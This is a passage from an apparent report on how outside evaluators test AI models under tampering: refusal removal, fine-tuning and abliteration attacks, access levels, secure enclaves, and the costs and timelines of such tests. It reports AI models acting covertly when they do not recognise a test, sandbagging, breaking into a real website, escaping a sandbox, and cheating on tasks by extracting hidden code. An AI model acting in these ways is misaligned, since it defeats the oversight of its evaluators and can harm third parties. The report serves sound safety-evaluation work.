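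Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data was fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and that the hacking set had no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. They also used simple tools, and they suggest that an attacker might gain more by putting the filtered documents back into pre-training. These limits would all mean that the true worst case is worse than the one they measured.

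OpenAI replies that assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice probably has, so the results help to set an upper bound on what a novice could get from the model. That is reasonable for a novice working alone, but it doesn't cover the attacker in OpenAI's own threat model, an expert who could post the tuned model for novices to download.

The comparison with rival models has the opposite bias, because Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival as well. They expect most of the differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, and rightly conclude that a rival that beats it is more capable. To check roughly what browsing could add to a rival, they also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1.

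The TroubleshootingBench results fit less well with the claim that rivals were close, because gpt-oss beat all three by a statistically significant margin even without tampering. The questions come from protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that nobody could find online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Wallace and colleagues compared the released model without browsing, since this was the fairest match for the rivals, and found another open model at or near its level on most tests but not all. They accept that the release may have added a small amount of new biological capability.

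The samples were also small, with 101 questions in SecureBio's virology set and 70 in another of its sets. A score of 50% on 101 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about ten points either way. Averaging over four tests narrows the interval, but some of the 3-to-5-point lead over DeepSeek could still be due to chance. Wallace and colleagues agree that the results are noisy. They also warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level, so they say developers should consider absolute risk too.

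All these tests measure the real danger only indirectly. Most consist of harmless questions about steps that someone making a weapon would find difficult, and none involves a person in a laboratory. OpenAI also points out that a text-only model is less useful for work that requires looking at a sample.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI designed the test, ran it and made the release decision. It brought in METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied hacking by AI agents, to check its method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and results from a rehearsal in which OpenAI tampered with o4-mini. They also had an hour to question the researchers who wrote the draft.

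The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, and some of the changes were substantial. It added the training data on protocol mistakes, replaced an outdated virology test and reported refusals separately from wrong answers. It also added a protocol test that models could not have seen during training. This appears to be TroubleshootingBench, the only test on which gpt-oss clearly beat its open rivals.

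METR made 17 of the recommendations and classed six as urgent. One of these led OpenAI to correct an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated how well models did, and to rerun every model. METR considers five of the six implemented and the other, a request for clear criteria for High, only partly addressed. It counts eight of all 17 as implemented, while OpenAI counts nine.

OpenAI also turned down three recommendations that the reviewers had marked as urgent. The first was to give the model several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in some experiments and expected little more from it. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it represents real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that no other test gave the same safety signal. The third was to compare refusals in open and closed models further, which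 OpenAI thought would reveal little.

Nobody outside OpenAI repeated the fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that experiments on this scale need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI laboratories have, so the company asked outsiders to review the work instead of redoing it. SecureBio tested the tuned model, which makes its results partly independent, unlike the rest of the study. But it could test only the version OpenAI had made, so it could not tell whether a different attacker would have made a more dangerous one.

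The review was also deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. The reviewers improved the test, but METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, it removed a comparison of the discussions of thresholds in the draft and the published paper, though it says its conclusions did not change.

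### How often developers report such tests

Few developers have published anything comparable. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open language models released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Six reports mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety. None mentioned training to resist tampering, and only OpenAI's covered a tampering evaluation. None of the reports on six widely used image and video generators mentioned one. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may run a test without reporting it, but gpt-oss was the only frontier case they knew of.

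Users have been much less hesitant to tamper. When the survey appeared in March 2026, people had already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at more than three million a month.

In 2026, Thinking Machines also reported such a test, for its model Inkling, but the model card describes only the first half of what OpenAI did, the removal of refusals. The gpt-oss study remains the more complete example.

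Other recent releases suggest that tampering tests have not become routine. Z.AI's model card for *GLM-5.3*, a 753-billion-parameter open model from 2026, states that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and that it more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. The card lists capability benchmarks but mentions no tampering test, although Z.AI may have run one during its pre-release safety evaluations. In November 2026, a framework by Z.AI and Concordia AI called testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release", as Tse and colleagues put it.

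Government testers have not always tested for tampering either. NIST, the American standards agency, published an evaluation of the safeguards on GLM-5.2, the previous model in the series. The evaluation covered only resistance to jailbreak prompts, although NIST acknowledged that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

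## The access an outside evaluator needs

NIST could have tampered with GLM-5.2 without asking anyone, because the weights were public. Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access if they want to tamper with a closed model, or with an open-weight model before its release. Some tests need only a specially prepared copy of the model, while others need control over its training.

### The least access each test requires

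*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, or a way to fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator read and change activations, choose the training objective, and use gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would affect its output.

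| Test | Least access required | Depth | What the evaluator loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the model with prompts | The model as users will get it | Black-box | Any chance to find problems before release |
| Measure ability without refusals | A helpful-only model, with outside filters switched off | Black-box | A view of what the model knows, because refusals and blocked prompts hide it |
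| Train on the evaluator's own data | A fine-tuning interface that doesn't screen the data | Grey-box | Abilities that the model hides behind wrong answers, and abilities that an attacker's data could add |
| Perturb embeddings or activations, including abliteration | Permission to read and change activations, with gradients to guide the search | White-box | Attacks that need no training, which can defeat defences against fine-tuning |
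| Train towards the evaluator's own objective | A custom loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise | White-box | Attacks designed around a particular defence, because the evaluator can only use the developer's standard training method |

Charnock and colleagues class a helpful-only model as black-box access because the evaluator only sends it prompts. The developer has done the tampering in advance, and the evaluator has to trust that the developer did it competently. OpenAI makes its helpful-only models by further training, which can damage a model's knowledge if done carelessly. An evaluator should therefore ask for general ability scores for both the helpful-only copy and the release version. A helpful-only model also doesn't show how easily an attacker could remove the refusals. It may not reveal sandbagging either, since sandbagging persisted after refusal removal in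 the auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues.

Evaluators lose the most when they can't fine-tune the model, because fine-tuning matched or beat prompt attacks on nearly all of Che and colleagues' unlearned models. Limiting them to LoRA sacrifices little, since LoRA did almost as well on TamperBench as changing all the weights. Access to activations matters most when the developer has trained the model to resist fine-tuning, because abliteration can still defeat such a defence, as it did with SEAM.

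Grey-box access can also reduce the number of queries that ordinary tests need. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some interfaces show these as log-probabilities. Suppose the lock model picks the right letter on a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 80 of them to estimate that figure to within ten percentage points, but one who can see the probabilities needs a single query. The reduction is smaller for long answers because many different wordings can be right.

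Another reason to give evaluators access to a model's internals is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, gives an example from joint work with OpenAI on o3. The model acted covertly in 13.2% of tests, and the rate rose to 24.2% when the researchers deleted the parts of its written reasoning that mentioned being tested. A normal prompt interface doesn't allow this kind of editing, and the method works only if the model writes down its suspicion. Anthropic detected unspoken awareness of being tested in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words.

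Some developers suppress this awareness in their own tests by adjusting activations. Apollo Research wants them to offer outsiders the same control through a hosted "steerable endpoint", so that an evaluator can change the model's internals without seeing them. The developer would still choose which pattern to adjust and by how much. Le and colleagues found that whether a hidden ability returns can depend on the size of such an adjustment, so an endpoint that only switches the adjustment on or off could easily miss the size that restores it.

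### Three levels of access and information

Charnock and colleagues define three levels, AL1 to AL3, that cover both access to the model and information about it. Each level includes everything in the one before. They designed the levels to make the European Union's Code of Practice more concrete, since it calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
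|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the model's written reasoning, and switches for the filters on prompts and answers | Topics left out of the training data and sensitive topics left in. Subjects covered by fine-tuning and safety training. The model's standing instructions and tools. Brief statements about the developer's own tests. A list of safeguards, with the design and accuracy of the filters. |
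| AL2 | Fine-tuning on unscreened data, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, and the filters' responses | How the released model connects to tools and data. The settings it runs with. A detailed description of the developer's test methods. |
| AL3 | Full access to activations, gradients and filters, and custom training objectives | A breakdown of the training data and how the developer selected it. The design of the software that runs the model as an agent. Full internal test reports and transcripts. Filter thresholds, safety training data, and the rules on staff access. |

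They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the evaluation. They think developers can clearly provide AL2 already.

AL2 doesn't quite fit tampering tests. Charnock and colleagues include seeing activations in their general definition of grey-box access but not in their list for AL2, so an evaluator at that level could fine-tune a model but not abliterate it. AL2 also adds no information about the training data. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model on biology papers needs to know how much similar text the developer filtered out and how much got past the filter. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether the fine-tuning restored knowledge or taught the model something new. Charnock and colleagues allow developers to mix levels, and the most useful mix for tampering tests is probably AL2 access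 to the model with AL3 information about its training data.

### Knowing which safeguards were on

Suppose an outside evaluator fine-tunes the lock model through the developer's interface, asks 100 hard locksmithing questions and gets four correct answers. The score may be low because the model lacks knowledge of locks, because a filter blocked the questions, because hidden instructions made the model decline, or because the interface dropped the harmful examples from the training data. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the low score is reassuring only in the first case, because the other three protections stay on the developer's servers. The evaluator can't tell these cases apart without a list of the safeguards and a way to switch off each one.

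An evaluator who doesn't know a closed model's configuration can also overestimate how dangerous it is. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute looked for jailbreaks that worked across the safeguards against biological misuse. The institute could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. By the end of testing, developing a successful attack set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing. A report that gave only the number of successful attacks would have left this out.

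Outside evaluators should ideally get several versions of the model that differ in known ways. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then adapt it to each added layer of safeguards. Helpful-only versions let them measure what the model could do once an attack got past the safeguards.

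The description should also cover the software around the model. OpenAI calls this software the "harness" and notes that it affects how well a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. If an evaluator gives the altered model a better harness than the original model had, some of the apparent effect of tampering may come from the harness.

### Deep access without a copy of the weights

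Developers rarely give outsiders their model weights. They can instead run the evaluator's tests on their own servers, invite the evaluator to work on site, or use a protected computer whose contents neither side can inspect.

With a developer-hosted interface, the evaluator uploads data or code and the developer's machines do the computation. This is the most practical arrangement for large models because the developer already has the hardware to train them. Fine-tuning on uploaded data needs little new software, since some developers already sell it as a service. Changing activations or the training objective requires building new tools, and OpenAI had to do custom work even for the British institute's prompt-based tests.

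When an evaluator tests a model through the developer's systems, the developer can see the evaluator's prompts, training data and results. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that most proposals for secure testing protect the developer and neglect this problem. A developer that sees the test questions may train on them, even by accident. It could also train its next model to resist the specific tampering attack it saw. OpenAI has offered some testers "zero data retention", under which it doesn't keep their data, but outsiders can't easily check this.

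An evaluator who works on the developer's premises could in principle run anything the developer's own staff can run, including custom training on the largest models. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* suggests a secure room like those governments use for classified material. The developer still owns the machines, so it can log every command and inspect whatever leaves the room. Evaluators have to put their secret questions on a computer they don't control, and large fine-tuning runs compete with the developer's own work for processors.

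Secure enclaves are the only one of these arrangements meant to hide each side's material from the other. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents the processor encrypts. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how one works:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
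2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in memory, so the company that runs the computer can't read it.
3. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software that is running. The developer and the evaluator each compare it with the fingerprint they expect.
4. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the test. The enclave runs the code only after both have approved it.
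5. The enclave releases the agreed results and shuts down, and the chip destroys the temporary key.

Each side may also want to hide some of its code. Trask and colleagues allow this if the enclave can confirm that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

They tested the method on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using safety prompts that no model had processed before. AVERI handled the prompts and judged the answers, and the model ran on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, a figure they take from Nvidia. The earlier *Attestable Audits* (2025) ran small models in enclaves on ordinary processors, which was about 100 times slower and 21.7 times as expensive as running them on graphics processors.

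The pilot fell short of the full design. Google could not rebuild the model's software entirely from open components, so AVERI could not inspect some of the code that ran or check it against the approved list. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the software fingerprint. An evaluator who worries that Google might look at the prompts therefore still has to trust Google to a considerable extent. Most of the pilot's authors work for Google or OpenMined, which built the enclave software, and they acknowledge these weaknesses. The pilot was still a large advance on a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the British institute, which used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

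No one tampered with a model in either pilot. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says training inside an enclave will probably be harder than running a model there, because it requires bigger changes to the infrastructure and makes mistakes more difficult to find. Training also needs more memory. At the usual 16-bit precision, running a model takes two bytes per parameter, so an 80-gigabyte H100 holds at most 40 billion parameters. Standard fine-tuning of all the weights takes around 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also stores a gradient and several running values for each one, so the limit drops to about five billion. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 H100s to run and 200 to fine-tune in full, with encrypted links between them. LoRA would need much less memory than full fine-tuning, but the whole model would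 still have to fit in memory.

Trask and colleagues say their next goal is enclaves that span many machines. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at ICML in 2026, proposes an interface that would let evaluators study signals from inside a model without seeing its weights, and would limit how much information leaves the enclave. The hardware is ready, according to the paper, but the interface is still only a design. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also finds a gap between the secure testing infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place.

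To run a tampering test on a large closed model today, an outside evaluator can realistically either use a hosted fine-tuning interface or work at the developer's office.

### Developers' objections

Developers worry most about theft of the weights. None of these arrangements gives the evaluator a copy, but deep access can still leak parts of a model. In its last step, a model might multiply a list of 8,000 numbers by a fixed table of weights to get a score for each of 100,000 tokens. Across all prompts, those scores can vary in only 8,000 independent ways. Someone who collects a few more than 8,000 complete sets of scores can count the independent ones to find the width of the model's layers. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 research by Nicholas Carlini and others that recovered architectural details from log-probabilities, and they warn that gradients and activations could reveal more.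 Limiting how many values each evaluator can extract through an interface can reduce the risk. A fine-tuning interface that returns only text avoids this leak.

Trade secrets are harder to contain, because people remember them. An evaluator who has studied one company's training data may later work with a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements, separate teams, and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not take them away. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's site. It also proposes waiting periods for people who move from auditing to industry jobs or from industry to auditing.

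Knowledge of safeguards creates a different risk, because the evaluator learns which attacks work and a leaked report could teach attackers how to carry them out. The proposed remedies are ordinary computer security measures, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, background checks, and logs of who opened what.

Charnock and colleagues think that developers can probably manage all these risks, mainly because banks, drug companies and others already let inspectors see sensitive material. The comparison is reasonable, but a stolen model may be more dangerous than stolen financial records. Developers' own experience is better evidence. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave government testers helpful-only models and details of their safeguards, and both reported that their safeguards improved as a result. But a small non-profit may not be able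 to offer the same security as a government institute.

The objections are weakest for open-weight models, where tampering tests matter most. The developer is about to publish the weights, so it needs to protect them only until release. Filters on its own servers won't apply to downloaded copies. The training data and methods may still be secret, but an evaluator can fine-tune the model without seeing them.

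### Keeping the altered copies safe

A tampering evaluation creates a model that is more likely or more able to cause harm than the original. Someone has to store it, control who uses it and eventually delete it.

Anyone who steals a tampered copy of a closed model gets both the weights and the results of the tampering. If the weights are going to be public, the main hazard is a leak of the evaluator's work. LoRA saves its changes in a small separate file, which anyone can add to their own copy of the model. If a file made during testing leaks, people could use it to remove the refusals from any downloaded copy on release day. That would save an attacker little effort, since removing refusals is easy. A leaked file from training the model on expert-written biology data would save much more, and so would the data itself.

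The evaluators could also misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. The log should therefore cover who used the altered model and what they asked it, as well as who copied the files.

A test can cause damage by accident. OpenAI describes an incident in which the security company Irregular gave OpenAI models a hacking exercise in a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. One model broke into that site, then found and used login details for it. A model trained for hacking and stripped of refusals could presumably do worse. Evaluators should block internet access with controls the model cannot change, and check the block themselves before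 the first run.

A sensible custody plan would keep altered copies on the developer's machines, or in an enclave, and let testers prompt them through temporary accounts. One person would keep a list of every copy, including backups and the checkpoints that training software saves automatically. Enclaves make deletion easier, because any encrypted data left behind is unreadable once the chip has destroyed the key.

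Deleting the modified model makes the result harder to check, because nobody can repeat the test on it. For refusal removal, the team can delete the copy and keep the settings, because remaking the copy takes little work. For a fine-tune in a dangerous field that would take a lot of work to repeat, it may be better to keep one encrypted copy until the release decision and any outside review are finished. Keeping the training data and settings after that preserves much of the hazard, because someone with the original weights could then rebuild the model.

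### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, outside evaluators mostly got early versions of models and versions with fewer safeguards. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final release candidates. It named the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its testers. For GPT-5, it let biology and cybersecurity testers try the model with and without safeguards, and let several organisations read the model's reasoning.

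The government institutes received more access than most outside evaluators. From May 2025, OpenAI gave the British institute helpful-only models, unreleased safeguards and its internal rules on biological misuse, and the institute sent back more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites for its user. CAISI later found an attack that took over a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. Anthropic gave both institutes its safeguard designs, a record of known weaknesses, and the live scores from its filters on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

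Both institutes could measure the models' abilities without refusals, but neither company's account of this work mentions fine-tuning or access to activations, so the accounts don't show that either institute could run the stronger tests in the table. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Trask and colleagues say that many evaluators do work directly with weights, but that these are usually people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. The best-documented case of outsiders testing a fine-tuned frontier model is still SecureBio's work on gpt-oss, and OpenAI had done the fine-tuning. In *Evaluation Awareness*, the think tank IAPS concludes that Apollo Research, METR and CAISI all lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

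Outside evaluators gained more access in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September, leading developers promised outsiders access similar to that of their employees. By October, Anthropic had given METR employee-level access to internal systems (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026).

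OpenAI started a more limited programme in November with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which give Apollo's team selected unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records, and the tools and computing power for independent tests. The terms also let METR sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and choose its own experiments within agreed limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests.

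The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, which comes closest to the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues found missing. But the work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The quoted terms for the other evaluators do not mention fine-tuning. Apollo's tools and computing power might allow it, but the team's job is to study how models behave, and none of its four stated questions is about what an attacker could do with the weights.

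NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say the programme falls well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. For a tampering test, internal messages matter less than a fine-tuning interface, but staff can explain which safeguards were on and what the training data left out.

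Developers can also withdraw access they used to give. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1, 2026, with relaxed safeguards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic let American organisations test the model beforehand but not the UK's AI Security Institute, which had never before been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

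## The people, computing and time required

Even with full access to a model, an evaluator can get a worthless result without the skill to make the attack work and judge the model's answers, or the time to finish before the release date. One competent person can run a few steps of fine-tuning on a small model in an afternoon, while a test that imitates a well-funded attacker on a frontier model can take a team and hundreds of processors weeks.

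### The team

Engineers who can train large models matter most, because a badly run attack gives a vulnerable model the same reassuring score as a robust one. An experienced engineer would have noticed that some attacks on TAR failed because they broke the model.

Specialists in biology or cybersecurity write the tasks and judge the answers. Without them, a laboratory protocol that sounds expert but would fail in practice may get credit. Adding processors doesn't shorten the time specialists need to read the answers. A biologist who spends five minutes on each of 1,000 answers needs 83 hours, or about two working weeks.

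A statistician decides how many questions and random seeds the test needs, and how to count awkward results. METR (2026) faced an extreme case of the counting problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It was estimating the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete half the time, but the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. Reinforcement learning on hacking puzzles could easily reward the same behaviour, so a tampering team needs to decide how to count cheating before the first run.

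Security staff keep the altered model and the effects of its actions inside the test environment. Anthropic reports that during external testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment it was running in, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. A team with nobody watching for this might miss it, and the model it is testing may have had extra training in hacking.

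The last role is a contact at the developer. An evaluator with five days who waits a day to learn whether a filter was on loses a fifth of the testing time. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison, like those that companies in other industries appoint for outside assessments. They also warn that developers may lack staff with the time or experience to set up secure access. Written instructions also help. For example, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness for outside assessors.

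Few organisations outside the large developers have all these people. Brundage and colleagues propose subcontracting and consortia. The gpt-oss test worked a little like this, with OpenAI doing the training and SecureBio supplying much of the biology.

### Cheap attacks and expensive attacks

Researchers often measure the cost of an attack in passes. In a forward pass, the model processes its input and produces an output. In a backward pass, the computer works out how each weight or input affected the error. Che and colleagues counted the passes needed to develop each attack on their eight-billion-parameter models:

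| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt searches guided by gradients | 2,560 to 25,600 | 10 to 50 |
| Prompt revised repeatedly by another model | 1,920 | 0 |
| Prompt assembled from plausible continuations | 630 | 0 |
| Perturbing embeddings or activations | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 to 16 | 1 to 16 |

The strongest attacks in the study were also among the cheapest, even counting the longer runs of up to 50 steps.

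Pass counts are only a rough guide to the computing and labor required. The texts differ in length, and one fine-tuning step in this study processed between 8 and 64 of them. The prompt the researchers wrote by hand counts as zero passes, although writing it took time. The table also leaves out scoring. A 16-step run with eight texts per step processes 128 texts, while scoring the result on all of WMDP-Bio takes about 1,300 questions, roughly ten times as many.

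*Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on defending models against harmful reinforcement learning, used 500 training steps for ordinary harmful fine-tuning attacks and 100 for reinforcement learning attacks. Teaching a standard open model to follow instructions from scratch takes 500 to 2,560 hours on one graphics processor, which the paper puts at 270 to 1,400 times the processor time of its attacks. This implies slightly under two hours per attack.

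Reinforcement learning isn't always expensive. It was for Wallace and colleagues because they were imitating an attacker who has millions of dollars and wants the model to gain new abilities as well as comply. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write an attempt, token by token, and a grader has to score it before the weights can change. An attempt at a biology question might include a dozen web searches, and an attempt at a hacking challenge needs a running system to break into. Someone has to build and maintain the graders, search tools and target systems.

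### Why small-model costs don't carry over

Two H100 processors have enough memory to fine-tune all the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model, but a trillion-parameter model needs 200. The larger model also needs 125 times as much computing per token if it uses every weight for every token. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which saves computing, but the machines still have to hold all the weights in memory.

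Larger models also change the engineering. A job on 200 processors has to coordinate many machines, where a job on two can run on one, and a fault in any machine can stop the whole run. Scoring also takes longer, because a frontier model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering a multiple-choice question that a small model can answer with one letter. The tasks that show what a frontier model can do may take hours.

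Hossain and colleagues had to cut back their testing well before that scale. They tried only two attacks on their 32-billion-parameter model and one on their 70-billion-parameter model, with shorter searches and far fewer training examples. Also, 16 steps may not be enough on a model a hundred times larger.

### Sizing a full test

The number of attack runs is the number of models, times the number of attacks, times the number of search trials. Multiplying that by the number of tests gives the number of scoring runs.

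Running the nine TamperBench attacks on 21 models took 6,741 runs. Hossain and colleagues searched over settings for the eight fine-tuning attacks, with 40 trials per attack on each model, which makes 6,720 runs (21 × 8 × 40). The embedding attack takes seven to eight times as much computing per run, and they ran it only once per model, using a published configuration. Each of the 6,741 runs needs a harmfulness score and an ability score, which makes 13,482 scoring runs. The ability test alone, at 560 questions per run, produces almost 3.8 million answers.

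Scoring a model repeatedly during an attack shows when a safeguard fails, but further multiplies the number of answers to score. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of how defences erode under continued training, ran 96 attacks of 3,375 steps each. It scored 21 checkpoints per attack, or 2,016 in total, each on 1,000 harmful prompts and 600 ability questions. That comes to 3.2 million answers, nearly as many as TamperBench's ability test required for about 70 times as many attacks.

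A developer testing one new model needs fewer runs, but each one takes more computing time. Suppose the team also tests three comparison models and an older control model whose safeguards are known to fail under tampering. Trying eight attacks on each model, with 40 trials per attack, requires 5 × 8 × 40 = 1,600 runs. If each run and its scoring take three hours on the team's only cluster, the whole test takes 200 days.

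The table shows how the team might shorten the work. In the four-week plan, set-up takes one week, and reading answers and checking the final weights takes another. In the one-week plan, the same tasks take three days in total. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Full test | Four weeks | One week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of computing | 200 | 14 | 4 |
| New model | 8 attacks × 40 trials | 3 attacks × 20 trials | 2 attacks × 10 trials |
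| Comparison models | 3 models × 8 attacks × 40 trials | 3 models × 1 attack × 10 trials | 1 model × 1 attack × 5 trials |
| Control model | 8 attacks × 40 trials | 3 attacks × 4 trials | 2 attacks × 1 trial |
| Repeats with new random seeds | None | 2 attacks × 5 repeats | 1 attack × 5 repeats |
| Total runs | 1,600 | 112 | 32 |

The team may lose little by dropping some attacks if it keeps ordinary harmful fine-tuning and one attack that needs no training. Cutting the number of trials is riskier. If one setting in ten works and the team picks settings at random, the chance of finding no working setting is 1.5% with 40 trials, 12% with 20 and 35% with ten. A search program that uses earlier results to choose settings should do better than this, but ten trials give it few results to use.

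The one-week plan cuts the comparison models most, so the team could learn something about what the altered model can do but very little about marginal risk. The control and the repeats are worth keeping even in that plan, because they guard against a broken attack or an unlucky seed and take only seven of 32 runs.

Spending more on computing can save some of the time, though the biologist still has to read the answers. Fifteen clusters could finish all 1,600 runs in the 14 days, but if each cluster needs 200 processors, that means 3,000 processors for two weeks.

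### How long evaluators get

The European Union's Code of Practice says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says assessing a substantially new system often takes at least that long. Charnock and colleagues would require 20 business days at their lowest level of access and more at the highest, because custom training and work on activations take longer. They found no developer that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days.

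Evaluators often get a week with a model. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had slightly less with Sonnet 4.5. The next table adds figures from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that Claude Opus 4.6 compiled from public documents and a person spot-checked.

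| Model and release date | Evaluator | Reported period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |

Many developers publish no figure, so these cases may not be typical. There is no sign in them that periods grew longer in early 2026. Open-weight releases can be just as hurried, as with the eleven days planned for Kimi K3.

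Some evaluators get no time with a model before its release. ITPro reports that AISI got no early access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, though it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release the same month. The American government had asked developers not to share unreleased models with AISI. It has since dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

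Two arrangements from 2026 come closer to the Code's figure. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a US executive order that asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days with models selected for their hacking ability before trusted partners get them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a month-long assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR did not tie that assessment to a launch, which may be why it could take a month.

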